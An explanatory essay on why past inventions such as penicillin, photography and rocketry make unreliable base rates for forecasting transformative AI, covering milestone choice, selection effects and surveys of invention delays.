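# Comparing the rate of technological progress across eras: why past inventions are hard to use for forecasting

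## How a past invention is turned into a forecast

To estimate when artificial intelligence will remake the economy, forecasters often take an earlier technology, such as photography, powered flight or electricity, and count the years between two events in its development. They use that number as a first guess for AI. When they use several technologies, they average the counts or look at the spread. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count.

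Many of these forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, a laboratory could build a very capable system some years before changes on that scale happened. A forecast has to make clear whether its date is for the system or for those changes.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

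Researchers usually divide the life of a new product or process into stages. In *Innovation*, a guide to the research literature, Fagerberg (2003) defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as its first commercialisation. Diffusion is its spread among users. For forecasting, it helps to define invention more strictly, as the first working example of a technology, whether or not that example is useful. The two definitions can give dates centuries apart. Leonardo da Vinci had ideas for an aeroplane, but he lacked the materials and, above all, a power source, which came only with the internal combustion engine some four centuries later.

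Implementation is everything between a working example and widespread productive use: engineering, manufacture, adoption, and the reorganising of work around the new tool. It can be slow, and Fagerberg says a lag of several decades between an invention and its first sale is not uncommon. A firm needs production skills, a distribution system and money as well as the idea, and sometimes nobody needs the product yet or a vital component does not yet exist.

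Economists usually trace the three-way split to Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote about innovation and capitalism in the first half of the twentieth century. But Godin (2013), in *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, finds the sequence of invention followed by diffusion among anthropologists, who had been arguing since the late nineteenth century about why distant societies have similar tools and customs. Some thought that people everywhere invent the same things independently, and others that inventions arise in one place and spread. The compromise was to treat invention and diffusion as successive steps of one process. Anthropologists and sociologists were writing down such sequences from the 1920s, and economists followed in the late 1940s.

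The boundaries between the stages are also unclear. In a 1986 paper that Fagerberg quotes, Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg called it a "serious mistake" to think of an innovation as a fixed thing that enters the economy on a precise date. The first cars and aeroplanes were crude and unreliable, and later improvements may have mattered more to the economy than the original machines did. So any date a forecaster gives for "the car" is partly a convention.

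### Four choices

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of past cases, taken as a starting estimate for a new case. The set of cases is the reference class. A milestone is the dated event at which a measured interval starts or ends. To get from history to a base rate, a forecaster has to choose:

1. which technologies to include in the reference class;
2. which milestone starts the clock;
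3. which milestone stops it;
4. what quantity to measure, whether years elapsed or something like output, price or speed.

None of these four questions has a natural answer. The difficulty of choosing cases is known as the reference class problem. Penicillin, the first true antibiotic, shows how much a forecast can depend on all four answers.

### Penicillin as an example

On 3 September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, returned from holiday and noticed that a mould had cleared the bacteria around it on one of his culture plates. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, the paper he published in June 1929 mentioned medical use only in passing, and neither his assistants nor outside chemists could purify the active substance, penicillin. In 1939 a team at Oxford University under Howard Florey and Ernst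 Chain began serious work on it. They showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection, and in February 1941 they injected a policeman, Albert Alexander. He improved within days but died after the supply ran out.

British industry had little capacity to spare in wartime, so Florey went to the United States, where a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, began work on penicillin production in July 1941. Its staff found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling, raised the yield tenfold, and drug companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that the United States had too little penicillin to treat a single patient in 1941, enough for fewer than 100 patients at the end of 1942, and enough for the Allied armed forces by September 1943. American pharmacies had it from 15 March 1945, and the British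 public could buy it on prescription from June 1946.

Here is how long penicillin took, in years, for three starting points and three end points.

| Clock starts | Enough for Allied forces (September 1943) | On sale in US pharmacies (March 1945) | On sale in Britain (June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming's observation (September 1928) | 15.0 | 16.5 | 17.7 |
| Oxford mouse experiment (May 1940) | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
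| Work begins in Peoria (July 1941) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

Every figure in the table is defensible, yet the largest is about eight times the smallest. Even the dates are slightly uncertain. Gaynes dates the mouse experiment to May 1939, while the American Chemical Society gives 1940, which fits better with the team publishing the result in August 1940. It is also unclear who counts as the first patient. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, mentions that Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully treated eye infections in newborn babies with penicillin in 1930. Penicillin took about two years to go from culture plate to patient if those cases count, but more than twelve if the first patient was Alexander, as in the usual account.

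The choice of start date can make a slow technology look fast. *Penicillin*, a history by the USDA Agricultural Research Service, which runs the Peoria laboratory, counts among the drug's wonders "the short development time from recognizing its value to mass availability". That is fair if development time is measured from when someone recognised the drug's value. Measuring from its discovery in 1928 adds a decade when hardly anybody was working on the problem. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, attributes the delay largely to scepticism and disagreement about penicillin's chemical and therapeutic properties. After 1941, by contrast, the US government took charge of production, considered more than 175 companies, picked 21, and gave them priority for building materials.

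The 16.5 years from culture plate to pharmacy partly reflect how hard the problem was and partly how much people cared about solving it. A forecaster who expects AI to keep attracting money and talent has some reason to prefer the lower rows of the table, though the wartime conditions behind them were also unusual.

Penicillin's progress looks different again when measured by output or price instead of years. By the American Chemical Society's figures, US output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944, a 79-fold increase in one year, and roughly doubled each year between 1945 and 1949. The price of 100,000 units fell from twenty dollars in 1943 to under ten cents in 1949, a drop of more than 200-fold. A writer can truthfully describe penicillin as a technology that took most of two decades or as one whose production rose very steeply.

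The remaining choice is which technologies to include, since penicillin is only one drug. According to Gaynes, French scientists identified sulfanilamide, an earlier antibacterial, in 1935, and it was on the market within two years. Penicillin took 16.5 years to reach pharmacies, but the average for the two antibacterial drugs is about nine. Sulfanilamide's time looks short partly because it is counted from a late start, when researchers already knew that the compound containing it worked in animals. Another forecaster might group penicillin with the atomic bomb, as wartime crash programmes, and get a different average.

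To apply the number to AI, the forecaster then has to choose a second start date, this time for AI itself. Three candidates come from *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks dates the first computational models of neurons to 1943, the victory of deep neural networks in labelling images to 2012, and today's large language models to about a decade after that. Adding penicillin's 16.5 years to each gives forecasts of about 1960, 2029 and 2039. The 1960 forecast is plainly wrong, and the history of penicillin gives no basis for choosing between the other two.

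Forecasting AI from a larger reference class, rather than from one antibiotic, would reduce the influence of accidents in a single history, such as the idle decade and the war. But it would not settle which date to count as the start of AI's development, and the way the cases were chosen could also bias the forecast.

### How cases get into the sample

A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when researchers choose cases, or cases survive, for reasons linked to the result. Three kinds matter when comparing technologies.

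Survivorship is the tendency of failed technologies to be forgotten. Brooks notes that all the companies formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a much-publicised transport scheme, have shut down, and a list of transport inventions drawn up fifty years from now may well leave it out. The same applies to the failed compounds of penicillin's era. Gaynes describes an exhaustive search that found no other drug against bacterial infection in the twenty years after the syphilis drug Salvarsan appeared in 1910, and few people write case histories of the compounds that did nothing. A forecaster who studies only successful inventions can learn how long they took, but not how often similar attempts failed.

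Selection on the outcome happens when someone chooses cases because they were sudden or famous, then uses them to judge how sudden technological change tends to be. Korzekwa acknowledges this problem in his own examples, which include flight, the telegraph, the laser, the transistor and penicillin. They came mostly from a project at the research group AI Impacts that looked for abrupt jumps in performance. Members of the public suggested many of the candidates, and the researchers favoured those with a clear measure of progress. He thinks there is a roughly even chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. Selection can also make progress look slow, as a collection of inventors famous for their long struggles would.

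Censoring is the loss of information about cases whose outcome has not happened by the time observation stops. Self-driving cars are an example. In 1987, Brooks saw a talk that showed one on a motorway outside Munich. Waymo, which he considers the clear leader in the American market, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's other cars. A study of how long technologies take to reach common use would have no end date for self-driving cars, so researchers may be tempted to leave them out.

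Leaving out technologies that have not yet reached common use makes adoption look faster than it was. In a made-up example, one technology took 10 years to reach common use, another took 20, and self-driving cars have still not reached it after 39. The two finished cases average 15 years, but the average for all three must be at least (10 + 20 + 39) / 3 = 23 years, even if self-driving cars become common tomorrow. The distortion is worst for recent technologies, because the slow ones among them have had the least time to become common.

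### What people in the AI debate use history for

People in this debate treat past inventions in three ways. Some take them as evidence that large changes need decades. One is the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who predicts in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Others see acceleration. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has a "law of accelerating returns", which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes as an exponential trend in technological progress. In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he cited 81 years of steady exponential improvement in computing, through relays, transistors and integrated circuits. The third position is that past inventions are no useful guide because AI differs in kind. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario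 *AI 2027*, comes close to this position. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks that arguments about what AI cannot do will then be moot. But it still makes some use of history, citing AI's uptake as apparently the fastest of any technology.

These forecasts are for different events. Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029, is for an AI that can do everything a human can. Narayanan's estimate of decades is for AI's effects on the world, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to ten years is only for the start of a self-improvement loop. Because their milestones differ, Kurzweil and Narayanan could both be right. Much of the real disagreement is about implementation, the time between a capable system and a changed economy.

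## Case histories: photography and rocketry

The three possible start dates for penicillin fall within thirteen years of one another. Photography and rocketry have much longer histories, with many more events that a forecaster could reasonably choose as a start or end point.

### Photography

A photograph needs a device that projects an image and a material that records it. The device, the camera obscura, is ancient. Light enters a dark room or box through a small hole and projects an upside-down image of the scene outside onto the opposite wall. The Chinese philosopher Mozi had correctly explained the effect by about 400 BC, and people began fitting lenses to the hole around 1550.

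The light-sensitive material came much later. In 1614 Angelo Sala reported that sunlight turns powdered silver nitrate black. Around 1717 Johann Heinrich Schulze used sunlight and stencils to print words on the contents of a bottle containing silver nitrate, but he did not try to make the prints last. Around 1800 Thomas Wedgwood and the chemist Humphry Davy recorded detailed outlines of objects, but they found no way to fix them, which meant stopping the rest of the surface from darkening too.

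The French inventor Nicéphore Niépce solved the problem by using bitumen, a tar that hardens in light, instead of silver. He coated a pewter plate with it and put the plate in a camera obscura at an upstairs window of his country house. A solvent would then wash away only the parts the light had not reached. Smarthistory's *Joseph Nicéphore Niépce, View from the Window at Le Gras* gives an exposure of between eight hours and several days, and a date of about 1826–27. The Harry Ransom Center in Texas, which owns the plate, prefers 1827. Its *Introducing the Niépce Heliograph* (2019) explains that the museum has renamed the exhibition around the plate, previously called "The First Photograph". The museum now describes the plate more cautiously, as the earliest known surviving photograph made with a camera obscura.

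The plate survives partly by luck. According to *The First Photograph*, an account of its history, it dropped out of sight after an exhibition in 1898, and the photography historian Helmut Gernsheim tracked it down only in 1952. Anyone who worked out the age of photography in 1940 had to do it without the plate that is now usually taken as photography's starting point.

Niépce's partner, Louis Daguerre, went back to silver. His daguerreotype was a silver-plated copper sheet, treated with fumes to make it sensitive to light. It needed only minutes in the camera and gave a sharp picture. The technical details became public in Paris on 19 August 1839. In England, William Henry Fox Talbot had made camera pictures on silver-coated paper in 1835, typically with exposures of an hour or more. In September 1840 he found that a far shorter exposure left an invisible image that chemicals could bring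 out. He introduced this process, the calotype, in 1841. It produced a negative from which a photographer could print many copies, whereas each daguerreotype was unique.

George Eastman's Kodak camera of 1888 let people take photographs without having to develop them. Customers took a hundred pictures and posted the camera back to the company, which developed the pictures. Kodachrome, the first colour film to sell widely, appeared in 1935. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera, and by the late 2000s most people who took photographs had given up film.

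### Rocketry

Chinese soldiers had gunpowder rockets by the thirteenth century, and for the next six hundred years rockets were weapons and fireworks. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a paper on reaching space by rocket. At its centre was an equation for how much speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and m₁ is its mass without fuel. Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder exhaust travels at roughly 0.8 kilometres per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 127,000 times as much full as empty. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, which cuts the ratio to about 23. Engineers can manage that by dropping empty stages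 on the way up.

Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket on 16 March 1926 in Auburn, Massachusetts, and it rose about 12 metres. The German army's V-2 made its first successful flight in October 1942, and the army began firing it at cities in September 1944. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union used a modified intercontinental missile to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, was partly reusable. In December 2015 SpaceX landed the booster of a rocket that put satellites into orbit, and in March 2017 it flew a used booster.

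### How far the answer moves

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze's silver prints (about 1717) | Daguerreotype made public (1839) | about 122 |
| Niépce's plate (1826) | Daguerreotype made public (1839) | 13 |
| Niépce's plate (1826) | Kodak camera (1888) | 62 |
| Niépce's plate (1826) | Sasson's digital camera (1975) | 149 |
| Gunpowder rockets (13th century) | Sputnik (1957) | about 700 |
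| Tsiolkovsky's paper (1903) | Sputnik (1957) | 54 |
| Goddard's flight (1926) | Sputnik (1957) | 31 |
| V-2 flight (1942) | Sputnik (1957) | 15 |
| Goddard's flight (1926) | Moon landing (1969) | 43 |
| Goddard's flight (1926) | Reused orbital booster (2017) | 91 |

For penicillin, the longest interval was about eight times the shortest. Among the four intervals ending at Sputnik, the longest was more than 40 times the shortest. That interval, 700 years, mainly reflects the limits of gunpowder. By Tsiolkovsky's equation, no amount of effort with that propellant would have put a satellite in orbit, so the interval is weak evidence of how long people take to solve a problem they are able to work on.

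The choice of end point determines what the interval measures. It took 13 years from Niépce to Daguerre to turn one man's success into a process that others could use, and 62 years from Niépce to the Kodak before people with no training could take pictures. The longer interval is closer to what a forecaster of transformative AI wants to know, but neither the Kodak nor anything else in the table changed the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

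Historians can also change their minds about how much a milestone matters. In *Remembering the Space Age* (2008), a NASA essay collection, editor Steven Dick notes that the historian Walter McDougall once described the start of the space age as a leap like animals' move from sea to land. By 1997, McDougall no longer thought that label fit what Sputnik set off.

### Start dates for AI

Brooks's three start dates for AI were the neuron models of 1943, the image-labelling result of 2012 and the large language models of about 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two other candidates are 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, and 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

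Here are the dates for transformative AI that result from adding three of the historical intervals to each.

| AI's clock starts | Plus 13 years (Niépce to Daguerre) | Plus 31 years (Goddard to Sputnik) | Plus 62 years (Niépce to Kodak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 1956 | 1974 | 2005 |
| 1956 | 1969 | 1987 | 2018 |
| 2012 | 2025 | 2043 | 2074 |
| 2017 | 2030 | 2048 | 2079 |
| 2022 | 2035 | 2053 | 2084 |

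Seven of the fifteen dates have already passed without transformative AI. The other eight run from 2030 to 2084. Their average is 2056, or 2042 without the Kodak column. Using the 700 years from gunpowder rockets to Sputnik would put transformative AI between 2643 and 2722.

Matching the stages of the two histories is a more careful way to forecast, but the match fails after one step. If the image-labelling result of 2012 corresponds to Niépce's plate, then ChatGPT, ten years later, roughly corresponds to Daguerre's announcement. Photography took another 49 years to get from Daguerre to the Kodak, which would put AI's equivalent of the Kodak in 2071. But ChatGPT needed no more training to use than a Kodak did, so by that standard AI reached both stages at once.

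### Breaks in the two histories

The photographic methods used from Niépce's plate to the phone camera have little in common beyond a lens and a dark box, which makes it hard to treat them as a single line of progress. Niépce relied on bitumen hardening in light, Daguerre and Talbot on chemical changes in silver compounds, and digital cameras on electric charge that light releases in silicon. Some of these methods were also dead ends. Niépce's process never "caught on", according to History of Information's *The Earliest Surviving Photograph Taken by Nicéphore Niépce*, and newer, cheaper methods had almost completely replaced the daguerreotype by 1856. Roll film owed more to Talbot's negatives than to either process.

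People also wanted different things from photography at different times. Google Arts & Culture's *Heliography* describes two uses for Niépce's process, copying existing engravings and recording views from a camera obscura. In the 1840s the obvious measure of progress was exposure time, which had fallen from hours to minutes. By the 2000s the cost of storing and sending pictures mattered more. The essayist Gwern notes in *Timing Technology* that Facebook became the largest archive of photographs ever, and argues that it could not have succeeded in the 1990s because it needs so much storage.

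The pace of progress in rocketry depended heavily on who was paying. The National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier* describes how the enthusiasts in the early rocket societies could not afford to develop crewed spaceflight and struggled to interest governments, which tended to dismiss the idea as fantastic or irrelevant. Governments took an interest only when rockets became useful for war and international rivalry. The V-2 was a weapon, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified weapon. France launched its first satellite in 1965 on a rocket that came out of its nuclear missile programme.

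Japan is a partial exception. Its constitution ruled out offensive weapons, so university researchers worked up from small research rockets and reached orbit in February 1970. That was more than twelve years after Sputnik, and by then everyone knew that reaching orbit was possible. This suggests that a country could reach orbit without a missile programme, though probably not as early. The 31 years from Goddard to Sputnik therefore reflect the Second World War and the Cold War as well as how hard the engineering was.

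Crewed exploration then stalled. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and for the next fifty years nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit. Rocketry had gone from a 12-metre hop to the Moon in 43 years, and a forecaster in 1969 who extended that trend would have expected people on Mars well before now. McDougall, in *A Melancholic Space Age Anniversary*, spoke of disappointment that humanity had done little more than the minimum people projected in the 1950s, and much less than they still hoped for in the 1970s.

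Money and politics explain much of the slowdown in human spaceflight after 1969. In *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce*, the spaceflight historian Launius (2014) recounts how cost overruns slowed the Shuttle programme, which missed its promised first flight date of 1978. In February 2010 President Obama proposed ending Constellation, the programme meant to return astronauts to the Moon. Launius wonders whether the country's commitment to human spaceflight had weakened so much that it seemed likely to end through attrition. Over the same decades, satellites for communications, weather forecasting and navigation became routine, so whether rocketry slowed down after 1969 depends on which use of rockets one counts.

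### The railroad and the space programme

In the 1960s NASA paid for an attempt to predict the effects of one technology from the history of another. In April 1962 it gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a $181,000 grant to study the space programme's long-term effects on society. One result was *The Railroad and the Space Program*, a 1965 book edited by Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In NASA's collection, Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology, recounts the project.

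Mazlish recruited leading historians of technology, business and economics. Each was to study the railroad's impact on one area, such as politics or the economy, and then reason by analogy to spaceflight's likely impact on the same area. Funds were short, and the contributors never met to discuss their work. Most wrote about railroads and added no more than a few paragraphs on space at the end. One reviewer, the economist Kenneth Boulding, said these paragraphs reminded him of the ritual tributes to Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian books.

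Mazlish's own chapter, on how to use historical analogies, has lasted better. He warned that analogies easily turn into myths, which can mislead as readily as they guide. Comparing two isolated features, such as a locomotive and a rocket, was nearly worthless in his view. A useful analogy had to compare whole systems, rest on detailed evidence, allow for trends over time, and draw on as large and fair a sample as possible. He also saw a problem that might have no solution: some changes happen only once. The railroad altered people's sense of time and distance, so later advances could not seem as new. He ended with five generalisations about large inventions:

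1. Their causes and results are complex, so historians have to study many factors together.
2. There is usually another technical route to the same economic goal.
3. They help some places and activities and blight others.
4. They develop in stages, with different effects at each stage.
5. A country's "style" strongly affects how they emerge and what they do.

The fourth is a good reason to distrust any single interval. The second was central to the chapter by Robert Fogel, an economic historian who later won a Nobel prize. Fogel asked whether the space programme would raise national income more than spending the same money elsewhere. He thought it would not revolutionise transport, and that its most radical contribution might be knowledge from places nobody could otherwise reach. Coopersmith considers this the most accurate prediction in the book. That may be generous, since John Logsdon,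 another contributor to the NASA collection, argues that modern states and the global economy now depend on systems in space. If so, satellites serving people on Earth are at least as important as that knowledge.

Fogel was right about transport, but partly for the wrong reason. He assumed that supersonic airliners were about to arrive, so a passenger rocket would save at most five hours on any journey. Neither supersonic travel nor passenger rockets became common. He also played down spin-offs, meaning new products and techniques that spread from one industry to others, because he had found them unimportant for the railroad. NASA took little notice, and in its first decade it spent nearly $35 million on studies of the space programme's effects, about half of it on tracking and promoting such technology transfer.

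Other expectations also held up fairly well. The business historians Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury noted that railroads often reorganised their management only after deadly accidents, and spaceflight has followed a similar pattern. Mazlish thought one of spaceflight's largest effects might be on how people saw the Earth. Coopersmith takes the rise of the environmental movement as confirmation, though that movement had many other causes. None of these expectations included a date. The most successful ones came from identifying a mechanism in railroad history and asking whether it would operate again.

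The study failed as a planning tool. It gave NASA's managers no list of lessons, and nobody brought the managers and historians together to discuss the book. Launius says it provided an outstanding overview of early American railroads but no compelling analogy with spaceflight. Coopersmith asks whether the exploration and settlement of the oceans or the Arctic would have made a better comparison. This is the reference class problem again, since the railroad seemed the logical choice to the committee in the early 1960s but the committee had no way to check whether it was.

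### Mechanisms and frequencies

A detailed case history is useful for showing what held a technology back. Wedgwood had a camera and a light-sensitive surface but could not fix the image, and builders of gunpowder rockets could not get a fast enough exhaust. A forecaster can ask whether AI faces a similar obstacle and whether more money would remove it.

Gwern argues that people often predict correctly what a technology will do but get the timing wrong, because they cannot tell when the last obstacle will be overcome. Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could see a videophone, and its commercial failure became a standard example of engineers misjudging what people wanted. By 2012, Gwern's aunt was making video calls to her daughter on an iPhone. Gwern argues that the early videophones failed because they were not good enough.

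One or two histories also cannot show how often something happens. The record explains fairly well why crewed exploration stalled after its greatest success, but a forecaster cannot tell from it whether one technology in three stalls this way or one in fifty. The century between Schulze's prints and Niépce's plate likewise doesn't show how common such gaps are. Estimating how common these delays are would take a much larger set of technologies, and photography and rocketry would be a poor start to it because choosing technologies that eventually succeeded introduces survivorship bias.

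## Surveys of many inventions: the time from possible to invented to useful

Researchers surveying dozens of inventions have measured two delays. The first is the time between when someone could first have built an invention and when someone did. The second is the time from the invention to its first sale or practical use. Penicillin, for example, took 16.5 years to get from a culture plate to pharmacies.

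Sociologists began this work, and *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) places two Americans, William Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan, among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically. In the 1930s, Gilfillan was writing about how to predict inventions. Economists concentrated on inventions that reached the market, which were easier to count because a first sale usually has a date.

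### From invention to first sale

In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) began with cracking, which splits heavy oil molecules into lighter ones that can be sold as petrol. He took nine commercial processes introduced between 1913 and 1950, traced each back to the invention where its general idea first appeared, and counted the years from then to the first commercial plant. The intervals ranged from 5 to 24 years and averaged about 12 (Enos prints 12.8, but the intervals in his table average 12.1).

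Enos called his choice of starting inventions "quite arbitrary". The longest interval, 24 years, is for the Burton process, and runs from an 1889 patent on cracking oil under pressure to the start of commercial operation in 1913. William Burton, a refinery manager, added the idea of cracking only one particular fraction of the crude oil in about 1910. Counting from that idea instead reduces the interval to 3 years.

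For comparison, Enos collected 35 inventions from other industries, from the spinning jenny to xerography. For these, he measured the interval from the earliest conception of the product in roughly its commercial form to its first commercial application or sale. The mean was 13.6 years, but the median was 8. Three slow cases, the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyro-compass (56) and the mechanical cotton picker (53), account for almost two-fifths of the total years.

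Most of the intervals cluster below ten years, but a few are very long, so 27 of the 35 inventions took less time than the average. Enos had expected the intervals to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bringing an invention to market involves many steps, such as raising money, building a plant and finding customers, and if each step takes a random amount of time, independent of the others, the total should be normally distributed. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 16.3 years, which is larger than the mean. In a normal distribution with those figures, about a fifth of the intervals would be negative, meaning that the products went on sale before they were invented.

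He chose the 35 because their dates were easy to find, and the nine cracking processes because they had been very successful. Every product on either list reached the market, so both lists have survivorship bias.

Four years later, the US government had its own numbers. Congress had set up a commission in 1964, partly out of fear that automation was causing unemployment, and the commission asked for studies of how fast technology was moving. One was by Lynn (1966), in *An investigation of the rate of development and diffusion of technology*, who examined 20 major innovations whose commercial development began between 1885 and 1950. He split each history in two. Incubation ran from the basic discovery, including proof that the thing was technically feasible, to the start of commercial development. Commercial development ran from the decision to spend money on a definite product to its launch.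 The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), published his averages, in years:

| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Shorter incubation accounted for 21 of the 23 years saved between the first period and the last. The Commission wrote that every step had accelerated, but commercial development took slightly longer between the wars than before. Lynn also found that consumer products took 20 years in total and industrial ones 34, and that innovations developed with federal money took 19 years, compared with 31 for those developed with private money. With only 20 cases, these comparisons may overlap. For instance, if most of the federally funded innovations came after 1945, it would be hard to separate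 the effect of funding from that of period.

The Commission also had results from the economist Edwin Mansfield, who studied 12 innovations in four industries and found an average gap of about 14 years between invention and first commercial use, the same as Lynn's post-war total. From these figures, the Commission predicted that major discoveries might wait "as long as 14 years" for even small-scale commercial use. It concluded that most of the discoveries that would matter economically in the next decade were already in commercial development. But the Commission was treating 14 years almost as a maximum, although it was an average in both studies. In Enos's table, 8 of the 35 inventions took 14 years or more.

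Lynn's averages and Enos's measure different intervals, since Lynn started from a basic discovery and Enos from something close to the finished product. Both also leave out the time between one invention and the next. Enos gives Thomas Newcomen's steam engine 6 years (1705 to 1711) and James Watt's much more efficient one 11 years (1764 to 1775). Neither interval includes the 53 years between Newcomen's first sale and Watt's invention, which were a large part of the time steam took to change the economy.

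Average intervals from invention to first sale are of limited use in forecasting transformative AI. Companies already sell AI systems, so if transformative AI only requires improving today's systems, that interval is over. If it requires a further invention, a forecaster could add Enos's median of 8 years to the date of that invention, but would still have to guess the date.

### When a delay is surprising

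The time from possible to invented is harder to measure, because nobody records the day something becomes possible. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at Roots of Progress, proposes counting from the point when two conditions are met. The science, components, materials and manufacturing methods the invention needs must exist, and somebody must be willing to pay what it costs to make.

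Even then, somebody has to have the idea, find the time and money, and work through the failures. Crawford expects this to go faster when there are more researchers, when they communicate quickly and when the market is large, and slower when there is a taboo against the invention. He therefore considers a delay of many years normal for a recent invention, several decades normal in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries normal before that. He isn't surprised by the half-century between Newcomen's and Watt's steam engines, or by the several years between the first popular smartphones and the first successful ride-hailing apps.

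The technical gate can be written as a simple rule. If an invention needs several prerequisites, then

earliest feasible date = date of the last prerequisite to arrive

According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, so powered flight was feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, roughly 15 years later. Leonardo had ideas for flight four centuries before them, but most of that time doesn't count as delay because the lack of a suitable engine was holding everything else up.

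Even 15 years may be too long an estimate of the delay. The Wrights flew gliders from 1900 to 1902 to learn how to control an aircraft. If that knowledge also counts as a prerequisite, the airplane became feasible closer to 1903.

An invention becomes feasible only when its last prerequisite exists, so overlooking a prerequisite can only make the estimated feasible date too early and the wait for the invention too long. Crawford used to be puzzled that navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the need was obvious. Then the historian Anton Howes pointed out that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out distant flags, so the system became feasible much later than flags alone would suggest.

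Someone looking for a missing prerequisite can usually find one. Crawford wrote that he couldn't immediately think of a gap his model doesn't explain, and a reader replied that the model therefore seems hard to falsify. If a small market or a missing part can always explain a long wait, we can't use the model to identify delays that need some other explanation. A forecaster would have to name the missing prerequisite in advance. Someone who thinks AI was held back by a lack of computing power has a reason not to measure its delay from 1943, but still has to say whether anything else is missing now.

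### Potter's survey of 190 inventions

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to apply this kind of reasoning to 190 inventions. He asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, when each could first have been built, and the model supplied dates for 166. Its "earliest plausible" date is when an inventor might just have managed to build the invention, and its "earliest straightforward" date is when building it no longer required unusual skill or luck.

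The earliest plausible date was within 50 years of the actual date for 64% of the inventions, and the earliest straightforward date was within 50 years for 90%. 18% of the inventions had gaps of more than 100 years. These gaps must be measured from the plausible date, because only 10% of the inventions came more than 50 years after the straightforward date.

Marginal Revolution presents the result as reassuring because most useful technologies arrive quite soon after they become possible. The exceptions include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which came fairly late. The first stethoscope was a rolled-up sheet of paper, so it is hard to attribute its delay to a missing component.

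The share of inventions that came late depends on how easy an invention has to be before it counts as possible. 36% of inventions came more than 50 years after they became plausible, but only 10% of the same inventions came that long after they became straightforward, which is a more reassuring result.

The 24 undated inventions matter less. If all of them had taken more than 50 years, the 64% would fall to about 56%, and if none had, it would rise to about 68%.

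The model's judgement is a larger worry. Claude was trained on histories of these inventions, including when each one appeared, which could have pulled its estimates towards the real dates and made the gaps too short. It could also have missed prerequisites, as Crawford did with the telescope, and made the gaps too long. Nobody can tell from the percentages alone which error is larger. Potter put the full prompt and the output for each invention on GitHub, so a specialist can check the reasoning for any of them. A stronger test would be for historians to estimate when a sample of the inventions became possible, without seeing the model's answers.

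Fifty years is also a very wide margin for forecasting AI. The future dates derived from photography and rocketry span about 50 years, so learning that an invention usually arrives within 50 years of becoming possible would do little to narrow the forecast.

### Working and useful

Surveys also need a date for the invention itself, and Potter and Enos date the ballpoint pen 50 years apart. Potter's list uses 1888, when there was a working device that could mark rough surfaces such as leather but was no good for ordinary writing. Enos uses 1938, the date of László Bíró's useful pen, followed by a first sale in Argentina in 1944.

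Dating the pen's invention to 1938 instead of 1888 would add 50 years to its wait in Potter's survey, which could by itself move the pen from the prompt inventions to the late ones. The later date has the opposite effect in Enos's survey, where the interval begins with the invention instead of ending with it. Using 1888 there would lengthen the pen's interval from 6 years to 56, which would raise the mean for all 35 inventions from 13.6 years to 15.1 but leave the median at 8.

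The date of the bicycle's invention also depends on what counts as a bicycle. Karl von Drais built the dandy horse in Germany in 1817. It had two wheels in line and a steerable front wheel, but no pedals, so the rider pushed along the ground. Pedals were added in the 1860s, and the chain-driven "safety" bicycle, which looks much like a modern one, appeared in 1885. Crawford, whose first popular essay asked why the world waited so long for the bicycle, now thinks that materials, manufacturing methods and the size of the market explain most of the delay. Those obstacles matter much more for the 1885 machine than for the 1817 one.

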